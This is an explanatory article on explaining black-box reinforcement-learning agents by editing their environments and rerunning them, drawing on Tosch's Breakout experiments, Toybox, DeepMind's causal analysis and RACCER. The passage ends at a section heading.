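# Explaining black-box agents by automated counterfactual experiments in editable environments

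## Explaining an agent by changing its surroundings and running it again

Counterfactual experimentation is a way to explain why a software agent behaved as it did. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes an environment, such as a video game, a simulated warehouse or a website, and chooses actions. The experimenter stops the environment shortly before the behaviour being explained, changes something in it, and lets the agent carry on. If the agent then behaves differently, the change is a candidate explanation; otherwise, the experimenter goes back and changes something else. Even a simple game can hold more than a thousand separate values to change, so a program runs most of the experiments, while a person sets the question, narrows the search and judges the results.

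Emma Tosch's *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation* (2020) applied the method to programs that play the Atari game Breakout, which is still the easiest example to follow.

### Breakout and an agent that plays it

In Breakout, a ball bounces around a walled screen with rows of bricks near the top. The player moves a paddle left and right along the bottom. Knocking out a brick with the ball earns points, and the aim is to clear all the bricks (108 in Tosch's version). If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life. There is no gravity, so the ball travels in straight lines between bounces. It starts in one of four ways: from the left, from the right, or from the centre heading to either side. Skilled players dig a channel through one column of bricks so that the ball can bounce around above the bricks, clearing more of them without returning to the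 paddle.

A state is a complete description of the game at one moment, including where the ball and paddle are, how fast they are moving, which bricks remain, and how many lives are left. In Tosch's version, a state has more than 1,500 values, most of which describe individual bricks.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. Tosch's simplest agent, StayAlive, has a policy that fits in three lines, where *x* is horizontal position:

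- if ball *x* is less than paddle *x*, move left;
- if ball *x* is greater than paddle *x*, move right;
- otherwise, stay.

StayAlive only keeps the paddle under the ball, so by design it never misses in normal play. It does not aim at anything. Tosch wrote it and three more elaborate scripted agents as test subjects for which the right answer was known in advance. If an automated search attributed StayAlive's move to the colour of a brick, the search would be wrong, because neither the agent's rule nor the ball's path depends on colour.

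The agents that people want explained are harder to understand. In deep reinforcement learning, a training procedure gives the agent a numerical reward for good results and gradually adjusts a neural network to increase that reward. The finished policy is still a rule that maps observations to actions, but it consists of a great many numerical weights, so a reader can't find a line in it such as "keep the paddle under the ball".

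A rollout is a run of the agent and environment forward from a chosen state, and a trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions. Programs get their apparent randomness from a generator that starts from a single number, called the seed. In theory, fixing the seeds of both the agent and the game reproduces a run frame for frame. Tosch notes, however, that modern machine-learning software sometimes has uncontrolled sources of randomness, and for such agents the experimenter has to compare how often things happen over many runs.

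### A closed agent in an open environment

The experimenter treats the agent as a black box, running it and watching it without using its internal workings. The approach depends on the environment being a white box, which means the experimenter can read and overwrite any value in its state, then restart from the edited state.

Sometimes an agent belongs to someone else and its internals can't be inspected. More often the weights are available but don't help much in explaining what the agent does. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a DeepMind technical report, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) point out that designers may know an agent's architecture, training algorithm and training data and still find its behaviour intractable to predict. A method that doesn't rely on the agent's internals can also be used on different kinds of agent. The same experiment works on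 a three-line script and on a neural network, so the script can be used to test the method.

This choice limits explanations to things in the environment, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and how the agent's behaviour depends on them. They will not describe how the network computes an action. Déletang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people can understand a statement like "the agent prefers green apples to red ones" but would learn little from a list of activations. That seems right for many purposes, though someone who wants to repair the network will need more than statements like this.

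### One experiment

Suppose StayAlive is playing and, at frame 500, the ball is at horizontal position 100 and the paddle at 120. The paddle moves left. An observer who does not have the code wants to know why. (The numbers are invented, but the rule above fixes how the agent must respond to them.)

The trace contains the full state at frame 500. As a check, the experimenter first restores that state and runs it again with the same seeds, changing nothing. The paddle should move left exactly as before. If it does not, some randomness is uncontrolled, and a difference in any later rerun could be due to chance.

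Next the experimenter restores frame 500 again and sets the paddle's position to 80, leaving the ball, the bricks, the lives and the seeds unchanged. This deliberate change to the state is called an intervention. When the run continues, the paddle moves right. The new run is identical to the original up to frame 500, where the experimenter changed only the paddle's position, so that change accounts for the difference in behaviour.

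A few more reruns fill in the picture:

| Change made at frame 500 | Ball *x* | Paddle *x* | StayAlive's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 120 | left |
| paddle moved to 80 | 100 | 80 | right |
| paddle moved to 110 | 100 | 110 | left |
| ball moved to 140 | 140 | 120 | right |
| one brick recoloured | 100 | 120 | left |

In the third row, moving the paddle to 110 has no effect on the action. An experimenter who had tried only that value might have concluded that the paddle's position doesn't matter, but a failed intervention shows only that the value tried makes no difference in that state. In the fourth row, moving the ball also reverses the action, so neither the paddle's position nor the ball's explains the action on its own. The action depends on which of the two is further left. The game doesn't store this comparison as a value, so someone has to think of it.

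Five reruns and a little thought are enough to recover the rule for an agent this simple. The task becomes a search problem when there are 1,500 values, the policy is unknown and the behaviour unfolds over dozens of frames. Tosch built a system called AutoExp to do this search.

### Three kinds of causal question

*Simplifying Causality* (2022), a review of how philosophers and scientists have defined causes, defines "counterfactual" as "counter to the fact". A counterfactual describes how things would have gone had something been different. In the experiment above, the paddle stood at 120 and moved left. The counterfactual is that it would have moved right had it stood at 80.

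The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of causal question in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), and ties them to seeing, doing and imagining. Counterfactuals are the most demanding of the three.

Seeing means observing which things occur together. For example, we can count frames in recorded traces to find how often the agent moves left when the paddle is to the right of the ball. This is written P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the outcome *y* among cases where *x* happens to hold.

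Doing concerns what happens when someone intervenes. If the experimenter puts the paddle to the right of the ball, how often will the agent move left? This probability is written P(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that the experimenter made *x* true, regardless of what would normally cause it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the everyday example of whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. P(*y* | do(*x*)) can differ a good deal from the probability of *y* when *x* is only observed. People who take aspirin mostly have headaches, so seeing someone take one makes it more likely that they have a headache, even though aspirin doesn't cause headaches.

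Imagining means asking how a case that has already happened would have gone if something had been different. For example, if the paddle was on the right in one frame of a run and the agent moved left, we can ask what the agent would have done had the paddle been on the left. "Why did it do that?" is usually a question of this kind. The notation is P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability of *y* had *x* held, given that *x*′ and *y*′ in fact occurred.

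The order matters because someone who can answer a question at one level can also answer those below it. The reverse does not hold in general, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) restates, so observations alone, however many, generally cannot show what an intervention would do.

The third question is hard to answer for the headache. The patient took the aspirin and the pain went away, but nobody can return the patient to noon and withhold the tablet to see whether the pain would have gone anyway. The answer has to come from a model of how such patients usually fare. Déletang and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that the analyst cannot rerun, where any counterfactual relies on prior knowledge of similar agents and cannot be verified by experiment. In an editable environment, the experimenter can restore the state, make the change and observe the result in another rollout.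 This is the main reason to build such environments.

### Why watching is not enough

Traces of an agent's play are easy to collect, and a few million frames might seem enough to show what it responds to without editing its environment.

Consider a second Breakout program that ignores the ball after the first frame. It stores four lists of moves, one for each way the game can start, copied from StayAlive's runs under the same seeds. It checks how the ball begins and plays the matching list. Its traces are identical to StayAlive's, so an observer cannot tell the two apart by watching more of the same games. But if the paddle is shifted twenty positions to the left halfway through a run, StayAlive brings it back under the ball, while the other program continues its list from the wrong place and can miss a ball it would otherwise have hit. Although this example is artificial, trained agents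 might also memorise moves. When Tosch tested trained Breakout agents and found puzzling patterns in which bricks they could hit, a memorised sequence of actions was one of the explanations that could not be ruled out.

Ordinary play has a milder version of the same problem. Any agent that plays Breakout well keeps the paddle near the ball, so the two positions are correlated in the data, as Tosch observed of the scripted agents. Frames with the ball far to the left and the paddle far to the right would show which of the two the agent was responding to, but they are rare. A competent agent's normal play can therefore be less informative than a clumsy one's.

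When two features always occur together, the data contain no frames with one but not the other. In one of DeepMind's test mazes, the reward was on the left whenever the floor was sand and on the right whenever it was grass, so an agent following the floor and an agent following the reward looked equally successful until the experimenters moved the reward. The probability that an agent goes left when the floor is sand and the reward is on the right cannot be estimated from the data recorded before that change. An intervention creates the missing combination. It also deals with confounding, in which a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the behaviour, because a value the experimenter sets no longer depends on what usually determines it.

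Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone can sometimes reveal part of a causal structure, and traces are a good source of hypotheses. But *Toybox* (2019), a paper on a set of editable Atari games, notes that researchers who cannot intervene in an agent's environment have only observational data for reasoning about the agent's behaviour. Published accounts had described Breakout agents as learning to dig channels. Tosch saw no way to prove such a claim false in the standard version of the game, which runs on an emulator that researchers could not readily edit.

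### Where the approach comes from

The term "black box" is much older than neural networks. Déletang and colleagues trace black-box analysis to early electronic circuit theory and then to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ross Ashby uses the name "Black Box theory" for the study of systems that an investigator cannot fully observe. The cyberneticians stressed that investigators learn about such a system by manipulating it, but they had no formal account of how manipulations relate to statistical evidence. Pearl and others supplied one only in recent decades.

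A within-subjects experiment uses each subject as its own control. The same subject receives both treatments, so differences between subjects cannot confound the comparison. This often fails in medicine because the first treatment changes the patient who receives the second. Software agents suit the design much better, because restoring the agent and its environment to their starting state keeps the first treatment from affecting the second.

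The practical habits came from software testing. *ToyBox* (2018), the first paper on those editable games, treated trained Breakout agents as software that should pass acceptance tests, the checks a customer runs before taking delivery of a program. Such a test needs a hypothesis. Tosch's dissertation later proposed having a program search for hypotheses, because people watching an agent tend to read human motives into it and overlook conditions that would not matter to a human player.

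In the DeepMind report, by contrast, a human analyst proposes the hypotheses, encodes them in an explicit causal model and chooses the interventions. The report acknowledges that this is slow and that its authors do not know how to scale it up, by automation or otherwise. Tosch's project is stronger at generating hypotheses, and DeepMind's is stronger at testing them.

### The task in order

The order of the work is flexible. Déletang and colleagues begin by probing the agent more or less freely, because this helps them see which questions are worth asking.

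1. A person chooses the behaviour to explain and the alternative to contrast it with, and writes a yes-or-no test for each, so that a program can tell from a trace which one occurred.
2. The experimenter prepares an environment that a program can stop, edit and rerun, and records the agent behaving in the way that needs explaining.
3. The experimenter decides which values the search may change, adds any useful quantities that the game does not store, and settles how long before the behaviour to intervene.
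4. The program makes a change, reruns the agent, applies the tests, and repeats until the alternative behaviour appears or the time runs out.
5. The experimenter takes the changes that worked and tries them again on fresh runs with other seeds, to weed out flukes.
6. A person judges whether what survives explains anything about the agent, or only shows that a ball placed directly above a paddle will hit it.

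## Turning a "why" question into one that can be tested

Suppose someone watches an agent play Breakout, sees the ball slip past the paddle, and asks why the agent missed. A program can't search for the answer until someone defines what would count as one. "The paddle was too far to the left" and "the ball was moving" are both true. Tosch rewords the question: what would have had to be different in the environment for the agent to hit the ball? A program can test this version by changing the environment and checking after each change whether the paddle hits the ball.

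The rewording picks one of several readings of the question. Someone who asks why an agent didn't go right may want to know what would have happened if it had. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain reinforcement-learning agents, reads "why not action *b*?" this way and compares the states and rewards that follow from each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one. These methods change what the agent does and look at the consequences. Tosch instead changes the agent's surroundings and lets it choose its own actions, so her answers show what the behaviour depends on but not whether it was a good idea.

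### Why this rather than that

Many philosophers hold that a "why" question carries a contrast, even when nobody states it. Miller (2018) reviews their arguments in *Contrastive Explanation* and gives the general form as "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, often called the foil, is the alternative the questioner had in mind. In one example, the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he was a robber.

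An answer that is good for one foil can be bad for another. In an example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opens the door because she is hot. This explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Anything the two cases share can't explain the difference. For example, the ball moves in both hits and misses, so its motion doesn't explain why a miss occurred rather than a hit.

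Miller also reports an objection from Dennis Temple, who argued that "why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about why "P and not Q" is true. Lipton replied that a full answer to that question would have to explain both P and not-Q, which is far more than the questioner wants. In an experiment, the contrast means that a change has to bring about the alternative, not merely prevent the original outcome. Freezing the ball in mid-air, for example, would stop the agent from missing it, but the agent wouldn't hit it either.

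### Outcome pairs

In Tosch's scheme, the experimenter writes two yes-or-no tests on a trace: P for the behaviour to be explained and Q for the alternative. Together they form an outcome pair, which is valid for a particular agent if it meets two conditions:

- **Both outcomes occur.** In the agent's normal play there is some trace *t* for which P(*t*) is true, and some trace *t*′ for which Q(*t*′) is true.
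- **They never occur together.** For every trace *t*, if P(*t*) is true then Q(*t*) is false, and vice versa.

The tests P and Q can both be false on the same trace. If P is "moves left" and Q is "moves right", a paddle that stays still satisfies neither. Q could also be "stays still" or "does anything except move left". It could not be "misses the ball", because an agent can move left and miss the ball in the same stretch of play.

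Miller's formal definition of a contrastive cause is less strict than Tosch's requirements on this point. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates it as a requirement that the fact occurs in the actual case and the foil does not. Tosch rules out any overlap between fact and foil on any trace, and she also wants evidence that the agent in question sometimes does what the foil describes.

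"Hit or miss" therefore fails for StayAlive. That agent never misses in normal play, so no trace satisfies the second test. An experimenter could force a miss by placing the ball low and far from the paddle, but no agent could reach that ball in time, so the explanation would be about how fast paddles move rather than about StayAlive.

However, the rule excludes questions about failures that an agent has not yet shown, which may matter most to someone checking the agent before putting it to use. Tosch accepts this limit. She wants to explain only what an agent could do in normal operation, and leaves the rest to researchers who study how agents respond to novelty.

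The first condition is also hard to check in practice. Tosch notes that the validity of a pair is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every agent and environment. In her experiments, she ran each agent for a single episode and counted a pair as invalid if either outcome did not appear, so she could easily have missed a rare behaviour. One of her agents, SmarterStayAlive, follows the ball as StayAlive does but shifts the paddle further sideways when it reaches either edge of the board. None of the eight pairs she tried was valid for this agent. The second condition is easier to meet, since the experimenter can usually write the tests so that they exclude each other.

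### How the tests shape the answer

A single frame rarely shows whether an agent is aiming or chasing the ball, so Tosch's tests cover a window of consecutive frames:

| Outcome | When the test is true |
|---|---|
| Aim left, right or up | The ball's horizontal position stays over the same third of the paddle for the whole window |
| Hit ball | The ball is heading down at the start of the window and later heads up |
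| Missed ball | The positions of ball and paddle show that the ball has got past, even if the game has not yet registered it |
| Move toward | The horizontal distance between ball and paddle shrinks for more than half the window |
| Move away | Ball and paddle move in opposite horizontal directions, and the distance grows, for more than half the window |
| Move same, move opposite | Ball and paddle move in the same direction, or in opposite horizontal directions, for more than half the window |

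These names suggest more than the tests measure. The test for "aim" uses only the ball's position relative to the paddle, not any target or intention. Tosch pointed out that StayAlive, which aims at nothing, might count as aiming left or right at the start of a game, while its paddle is still travelling towards the ball, if the window were short enough. The test for a hit uses only the ball's vertical position, so taken literally it would also count a ball above the wall bouncing off the top of a brick, far from the paddle.

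The length of the window matters too. StayAlive's paddle jerks back and forth under the ball, for example left, left, right, left, left, right. A test on one frame could come out either way, depending on which frame the experimenter picked. By design, StayAlive never moves away from the ball, and Tosch expected any "move away" result to come from this jerking combined with the choice of window.

A search can return a value that the test itself uses as the explanation. The aiming test compares the ball's position with the paddle's, so moving the paddle can change the result directly, whatever the agent's policy. Tosch considers these poor explanations because the experimenter could have found them by reading the test. She would rather find a value that the policy uses but the test does not.

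The choice of alternative can determine whether a simple explanation exists. Suppose SmarterStayAlive is at the left edge of the board and counts as aiming right. If the alternative is "aims up", Tosch predicted that moving the ball to one of the central columns should be enough, because there the agent goes back to centring its paddle. If the alternative is "aims left", the experimenter would probably have to move both ball and paddle, since moving just one might make the agent miss. A search that changed one value at a time could then explain why the agent aims right rather than up, but fail to explain why it aims right rather than left.

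Tosch checked by hand that a sample of the detected outcomes matched what a human observer would expect from their names. She did not try to make the tests catch every instance. She wrote both the tests and the scripted agents, and recommended that different people do the two jobs in future.

### Strong explanations

With a valid pair in hand, the experimenter can state what a successful change is. Let *s* be a state from the agent's normal play, and let *f* be an intervention that sets some variables to new values, so that *f*(*s*) is the edited state. Write run(*s*, γ) for the trace that results when agent and environment continue from *s* with seeds γ. (Tosch writes this out as repeated application of the environment's transition function and the agent's policy.) The change is a **strong counterfactual explanation** if

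P(run(*s*, γ)) and Q(run(*f*(*s*), γ)) are both true.

An edit to the state is a strong explanation if the agent produces the observed outcome from the original state and the alternative from the edited one, with the same seeds both times. For example, StayAlive moved left when its paddle was at 120 and right when its paddle was at 80, so changing the paddle's position to 80 was a strong explanation of "left rather than right".

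A strong explanation covers only one state and one set of seeds, and might not hold with others.

The definition also lets in irrelevant changes. If moving the paddle to 80 reverses StayAlive's action, so does moving it to 80 and recolouring a brick. Both count as strong explanations because Tosch allows any set of changes that produces the alternative. An experimenter who changes several values at once has to find out separately which of them mattered.

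### Weak explanations, and a flaw in the definition

For agents whose randomness the experimenter can't control, Tosch gives a statistical definition. Using Pr for probability, since P already names a test, a change from *v* to *v*′ is a **weak counterfactual explanation** if

Pr(Q | do(*V* = *v*′), rest) > Pr(P | *V* = *v*, rest).

"Rest" means all other variables keep their values. The left side is the probability of the alternative after the change, and the right side is the probability of the observed outcome without the change.

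This test compares two different outcomes under two different conditions, so it doesn't measure whether the change made the alternative more likely. Two invented cases show how it can give the wrong answer. In case A, the change lowers the alternative's probability from 0.6 to 0.5, but it passes because the observed outcome's probability before the change was only 0.3. In case B, the change raises the alternative's probability from 0.05 to 0.6, but it fails because the observed outcome's probability before the change was 0.9.

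| Case | Alternative before | Alternative after | Observed outcome before | Passes as written? | Alternative more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| B | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| StayAlive, paddle moved to 80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |

In the last row, StayAlive is certain to move left from the original state and certain to move right from the edited one. No edit could work better, but this one fails the weak definition because 1 is not greater than 1. The weak definition, as written, is therefore not a looser version of the strong one.

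Choosing a pair in which one outcome or the other must always happen doesn't help. Let *q* be the probability of the alternative before the change and *q*′ its probability afterwards. The observed outcome then has probability 1 − *q* before the change, so the condition becomes *q* + *q*′ > 1. Swapping *q* and *q*′ doesn't affect this condition, so a change that lowers the alternative's probability from 0.8 to 0.4 passes, just as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 does.

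The repair is to compare the same outcome with and without the change:

Pr(Q | do(*V* = *v*′), rest) > Pr(Q | do(*V* = *v*), rest).

Case A now fails (0.5 against 0.6), while case B (0.6 against 0.05) and StayAlive (1 against 0) pass. An experimenter would probably also want to require a minimum difference, since a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 explains very little.

When Tosch discusses ruling out chance findings, she uses an odds ratio, which is closer to this repair. It compares the odds of the two outcomes with and without the change, so it includes both outcomes under both conditions. It can still mislead when neither outcome is common. Suppose a change lowers the probability of the alternative from 0.6 to 0.5 and that of the observed outcome from 0.3 to 0.1. The odds in favour of the alternative rise from 2 to 5, although the alternative has become less likely. Reporting the separate probabilities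 alongside the ratio would show this.

### Which explanation is better?

A search may turn up several changes that work, and people will want the best one. Tosch sketches what an **optimal counterfactual explanation** might look like. It would use the smallest set of variables, with new values *v*′ that maximise

Pr(Q | do(*V* = *v*′), rest),

subject to making *d*(*v*, *v*′) as small as possible, where *d* is some measure of the distance between old and new values. In words, change as few things as possible, by as little as possible, and make the alternative as likely as possible.

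These aims conflict. Suppose moving the paddle 10 positions produces the alternative in 70% of runs, and moving it 40 positions produces it in 95%. The smaller change is less reliable, and the formula has no rule for trading size against reliability. Tosch offers the formula only as a form that an eventual definition might take, and discusses three possible standards for ranking explanations.

Looking for the smallest change works for positions on a screen, where 10 is clearly less than 40. It works badly for many other values, even numerical ones. For example, the wall of bricks in Breakout can be encoded as a single number with 108 binary digits, one for each brick. The numbers 2¹⁰⁷ − 1 and 2¹⁰⁷ are neighbours, but they differ in every digit, so going from one to the other removes every brick that was present and adds every brick that was missing. The experimenter has to invent a more sensible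 measure of distance, and Tosch thought that validating one might take studies with human subjects or extensive domain knowledge.

One way to choose a counterfactual is to change the fewest variables. Rewriting most of the state would probably change what the agent does, but a list of hundreds of edits would explain nothing to a reader. However, the number of variables changed depends on how the programmer stored the state. Recolouring the top row of bricks, which a person would call one change, requires many changes in the program.

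An experimenter can also rank changes by the ratio between the outcome's probability under the change and its probability under the control. This method needs no distance measure, and it can rank single-variable explanations by how likely each is to change the outcome. It requires good probability estimates, which means running many reruns or, when experiments are impossible, facing the usual difficulties of inferring causes from observational data. A large, strange change can also rank first simply because it always changes the outcome.

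Optimisation methods use a score to decide where to search next. Tosch thought it was too early to search for the best explanation because researchers had not agreed on what makes one explanation better than another, so any score would have relied on an arbitrary choice. Her program AutoExp stops at the first change that produces the alternative and leaves a person to judge whether it is a good explanation. This was sensible for a prototype, but the order in which the program tries changes affects which explanation the person sees.

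### What later work on reinforcement learning adds

Most research on counterfactual explanation has dealt with models that make one prediction from one input, such as whether to approve a loan. Counterfactuals for these models are usually defined by the variables someone could change and the score the model would then return. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) argue that both parts of this definition need to be broader for agents that act over time.

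In their account, the score can be a single action, a plan or a whole policy. A passenger in a self-driving car is more likely to ask why the car took this route than why the steering angle changed slightly. Tosch's tests over windows of frames already partly address such questions about longer stretches of behaviour.

Gajcin and Dusparic extend the variables beyond the state to include the agent's current goal, its preferences among competing objectives, unexpected events, and social or legal expectations. In one of their examples, a robot taxi takes a detour with a passenger on board. The useful explanation is that it is going to collect somebody else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to drop off the current passenger. In another, a car fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front, and the explanation is that it would have braked if it had preferred safety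 to speed.

How far an experimenter can test such claims depends on where the agent's goal is stored. If the taxi's next destination is a value in the environment, the experimenter can change it like any other variable. If a preference for speed exists only in the weights of a trained network, an experimenter who treats the agent as a black box cannot edit it. They could train a second agent with a different preference, but that would compare two agents rather than explain the first. Gajcin and Dusparic note that an agent following its current policy is unlikely to reach states in which it pursues another goal, and they leave open how to search for such states.

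They also criticise using similarity as a proxy for how easily one state could become another. In their chess example, a method searches for a position in which a particular move would be best. It returns one that looks much like the original but can't be reached from it by any sequence of legal moves, so a player can't use the result.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) turns this criticism into three measures, which guide a search through possible sequences of actions. *Reachability* is the number of actions needed to get from the original state to the proposed one. *Stochastic certainty* is how likely the agent is to make the desired choice on arrival, given that the environment may change along the way. The method estimates it by simulating the sequence repeatedly, ten times in the paper's experiments. *Fidelity* reflects how likely the agent is to take those actions itself. If an agent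 prefers the blue key to the red one, an explanation that begins "if it had picked up the red key" may mislead readers about how it behaves.

RACCER combines the three measures in a weighted sum and presents the candidate with the best total. This gives the search a score to optimise, which Tosch did not have. But someone still has to choose the three weights, and people who disagree about what makes a good explanation would choose different ones.

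The choice of standard affects how methods compare. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested four methods on 100 states from a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. One method generates new states with a neural network trained on recorded ones, and the other three are versions of RACCER. All four scored between 0.55 and 0.57 on proximity, a measure of similarity to the original state. But on sparsity, where a lower score means fewer changed features, the original RACCER scored 0.31 and the neural network 0.69. Only 82% of the network's states obeyed basic constraints, such as a station not holding more bikes than its capacity, compared with 100% for the other methods.

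Whether an explanation needs to be reachable depends on what it is for. Psychologists distinguish counterfactuals ("if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan") from *prefactuals* ("if you raise your income, you will get the next one"). A prefactual is advice, so it is useless if nobody can follow it. Gajcin and colleagues have separate versions of RACCER for the two, one that alters the agent's past actions and one that looks for future actions leading to a different decision.

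For a question about the past, such as "Why did the agent miss the ball?", an unreachable state can be the most informative one. For example, a competent agent may never reach a state with the paddle and ball at opposite sides of the screen. Tosch conjectured that experimenters can identify some causal effects only by using states that no agent would reach in ordinary play, but she left the proof to future work.

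## Preparing an environment that can be stopped, edited and rerun

Most training environments don't allow this kind of experiment. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for reinforcement learning, runs the original games on an emulator. *Toybox* notes that the environment exports a game's state either as an image of 160 by 210 pixels or as 1,024 bits of memory. Neither contains a value labelled "paddle position", and the games' source code isn't public. Researchers who want to edit these games have either rebuilt them or worked out what each part of the memory does.

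### What the environment has to offer

The experiments depend on five features of the environment:

- The experimenter can read and overwrite the state, preferably through values with meaningful names.
- A program can restart the environment from any moment of a recorded run. Otherwise it would have to replay the game from the beginning for every change.
- The experimenter can set the seeds, to rule out chance differences between runs.
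- The environment runs fast, because a search may need many thousands of reruns.
- The rules still apply after an edit. If the experimenter moves the ball, the game should carry on from the new position, bouncing the ball off whatever it now meets.

A driving simulator, or the sandbox in which a language-model agent works, would need the same features.

In Tosch's formal statement of the last requirement, the agent's policy and the environment's rules must both produce a result for every state the experimenter might create. For real software, she suggests running the program and seeing whether it crashes. This check is useful, but it won't catch an environment that undoes the edit without crashing.

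### Turning chance into a fixed input

Déletang and colleagues explain why fixing the seed lets an experimenter rewind a run and branch off from it. Let *w*ₜ be the state of the environment at step *t* and *a*ₜ the agent's action. In a random environment, the previous state and action determine only the probabilities of the next state:

*w*ₜ ~ P(*w*ₜ | *w*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

The same process can be written as an ordinary function with one extra input, the seed ω:

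*w*ₜ = W(*w*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, ω)

Déletang and colleagues do the same for what the agent observes, what it remembers and how it acts. Once ω is fixed, each step follows from the one before, so the simulator can return to any point and reproduce what came next. Editing the state at step 2 creates a branch that shares step 1 with the original run. Changing the seed at step 1 creates a new run, which is useful for estimating how often something happens but not for finding out what would have happened in the original run.

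The simulator has to restore the agent's memory as well as the game. Otherwise, an agent with memory will start the new branch with information from the old one. Agents without internal memory can have a mild form of this problem. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, so just after an edit they may see the paddle in its old place in three frames and in its new place in one. Their next few actions might be a response to the jump. The experimenter can avoid this by making the edit before play begins, if the question allows it.

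Even with the same seed, the original and edited runs can have different random events after they branch. A random number generator supplies numbers in order, so if the edit makes the game use one extra number, perhaps to choose a direction for an enemy, every later draw shifts by one place. The edit still caused any differences that follow, but it may have done so by changing these random events rather than by giving the agent something different to respond to. Using separate generators for the agent and for each random part of the game would reduce the problem, as would repeating the test with other seeds.

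### Rebuilding the games

Tosch and three colleagues built Toybox by rewriting Breakout, Amidar (a maze game similar to Pac-Man) and Space Invaders (a shooting game) in the programming language Rust. A user can pause a game at any frame, export its state as a text file of named values, change the file and resume play. The state holds whatever can change between frames. A separate file holds settings that normally stay fixed during a game, and changing them usually means starting a new game.

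The rebuilt games are also faster than the emulated ones. *Toybox* reports these speeds on a MacBook Air, in frames per second:

| Game | Emulator alone | Toybox alone | Emulator through Gym | Toybox through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52,000 | 230,000 | 3,400 | 7,200 |
| Amidar | 61,000 | 250,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Space Invaders | 55,000 | 120,000 | 3,900 | 5,200 |

Gym is the standard Python interface between agents and environments, and using it reduces speed by about 95%, so the slower figures are the relevant ones for most experiments. At 7,200 frames per second, changing each of Breakout's 1,500 values once and running the game for 50 frames after each change would take about ten seconds, not counting the agent's own computation. Trying ten new values for each, with thirty seeds per value, would take nearly an hour.

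Tosch and her colleagues could not copy the games exactly because the original code is unavailable and the written descriptions are unreliable. Atari's own Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. They instead checked whether agents learned equally well in the original and Toybox versions. For each version of each game, they trained thirty agents, using three algorithms with ten seeds each, for 50 million steps per agent. The agents' scores and rankings were roughly similar in the two versions, except in Space Invaders, where the scores weren't comparable because Toybox includes only the first level.

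Although the two versions of Breakout are similarly difficult, Tosch later found that agents trained in one couldn't score in the other. A researcher who wants to explain an existing Breakout agent may therefore have to train a new agent in Toybox and explain that one instead.

### Breakout and Space Invaders tests

The first Toybox experiments tested expectations that people already had about trained agents. One Breakout test launched the ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, although normal games use only a few starting angles. The agent coped with most of them, though its scores varied a good deal. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no agent could have done better, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. Vertical launches revealed more about the agent, which sometimes kept the ball going straight up and down in the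 middle of the board, hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle and making no progress.

The experimenters also tested the claim that agents learn to dig tunnels. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that aimed at nearly finished tunnels should have done this quickly wherever the tunnel was. This agent cleared one central column very quickly, took a little longer over the next column and some bricks in the upper left, and was slow almost everywhere else. The median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. When the experimenters watched the agent play, they saw it send the ball to the same places regardless of the board.

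That is good evidence against a general ability to aim at tunnels. The agent may still benefit from a tunnel in the column where it most often hits the ball, but the tunnel would then be a result of that habit, not the reason for it.

The Space Invaders test was less informative. The player can hide from enemy fire behind three shields, so the experimenters removed two to see whether the agent would spend more time behind the third. The agent kept to its usual positions, even when they removed all three. It may not have learned to use the shields, but random actions score fairly well in this version of the game, so an agent has little reason to learn.

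### An edit that undoes itself

In Amidar, the player covers the lines of a maze while avoiding enemies. The enemies in the original game seem to follow fixed loops, which Toybox reproduces with a lookup table of each enemy's position at each step. If an experimenter moves an enemy next to the player to test whether the agent avoids it, the enemy jumps back to its listed position at the next step.

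Nothing crashes, and the experimenter may see no error. The agent carries on as before, which looks like evidence that it ignores enemies. Reading the enemy's position again after the next step would expose the mistake, and an automated search should probably make this check after every edit. (Other games have similar traps, such as a second copy of a value that overwrites the edited one.)

Toybox lets the experimenter replace the table with rules that depend on where an enemy is now. Tosch and her colleagues tried three:

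- the movement pattern that players believe the original game uses;
- a random turn at every junction;
- random turns until the enemy sees the player, followed by pursuit.

They then started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well, and the experimenters found that it was using up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies unharmed, at the start of the game. At first it had appeared to have learned to avoid danger. Without jumps, it died quickly under all three new rules but not under the lookup table. The experimenters concluded that agents might have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. The detailed results come from a single agent. The random rule is probably the fairer test, because pursuing enemies are harder for any player to escape.

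### Testing what saliency maps suggest

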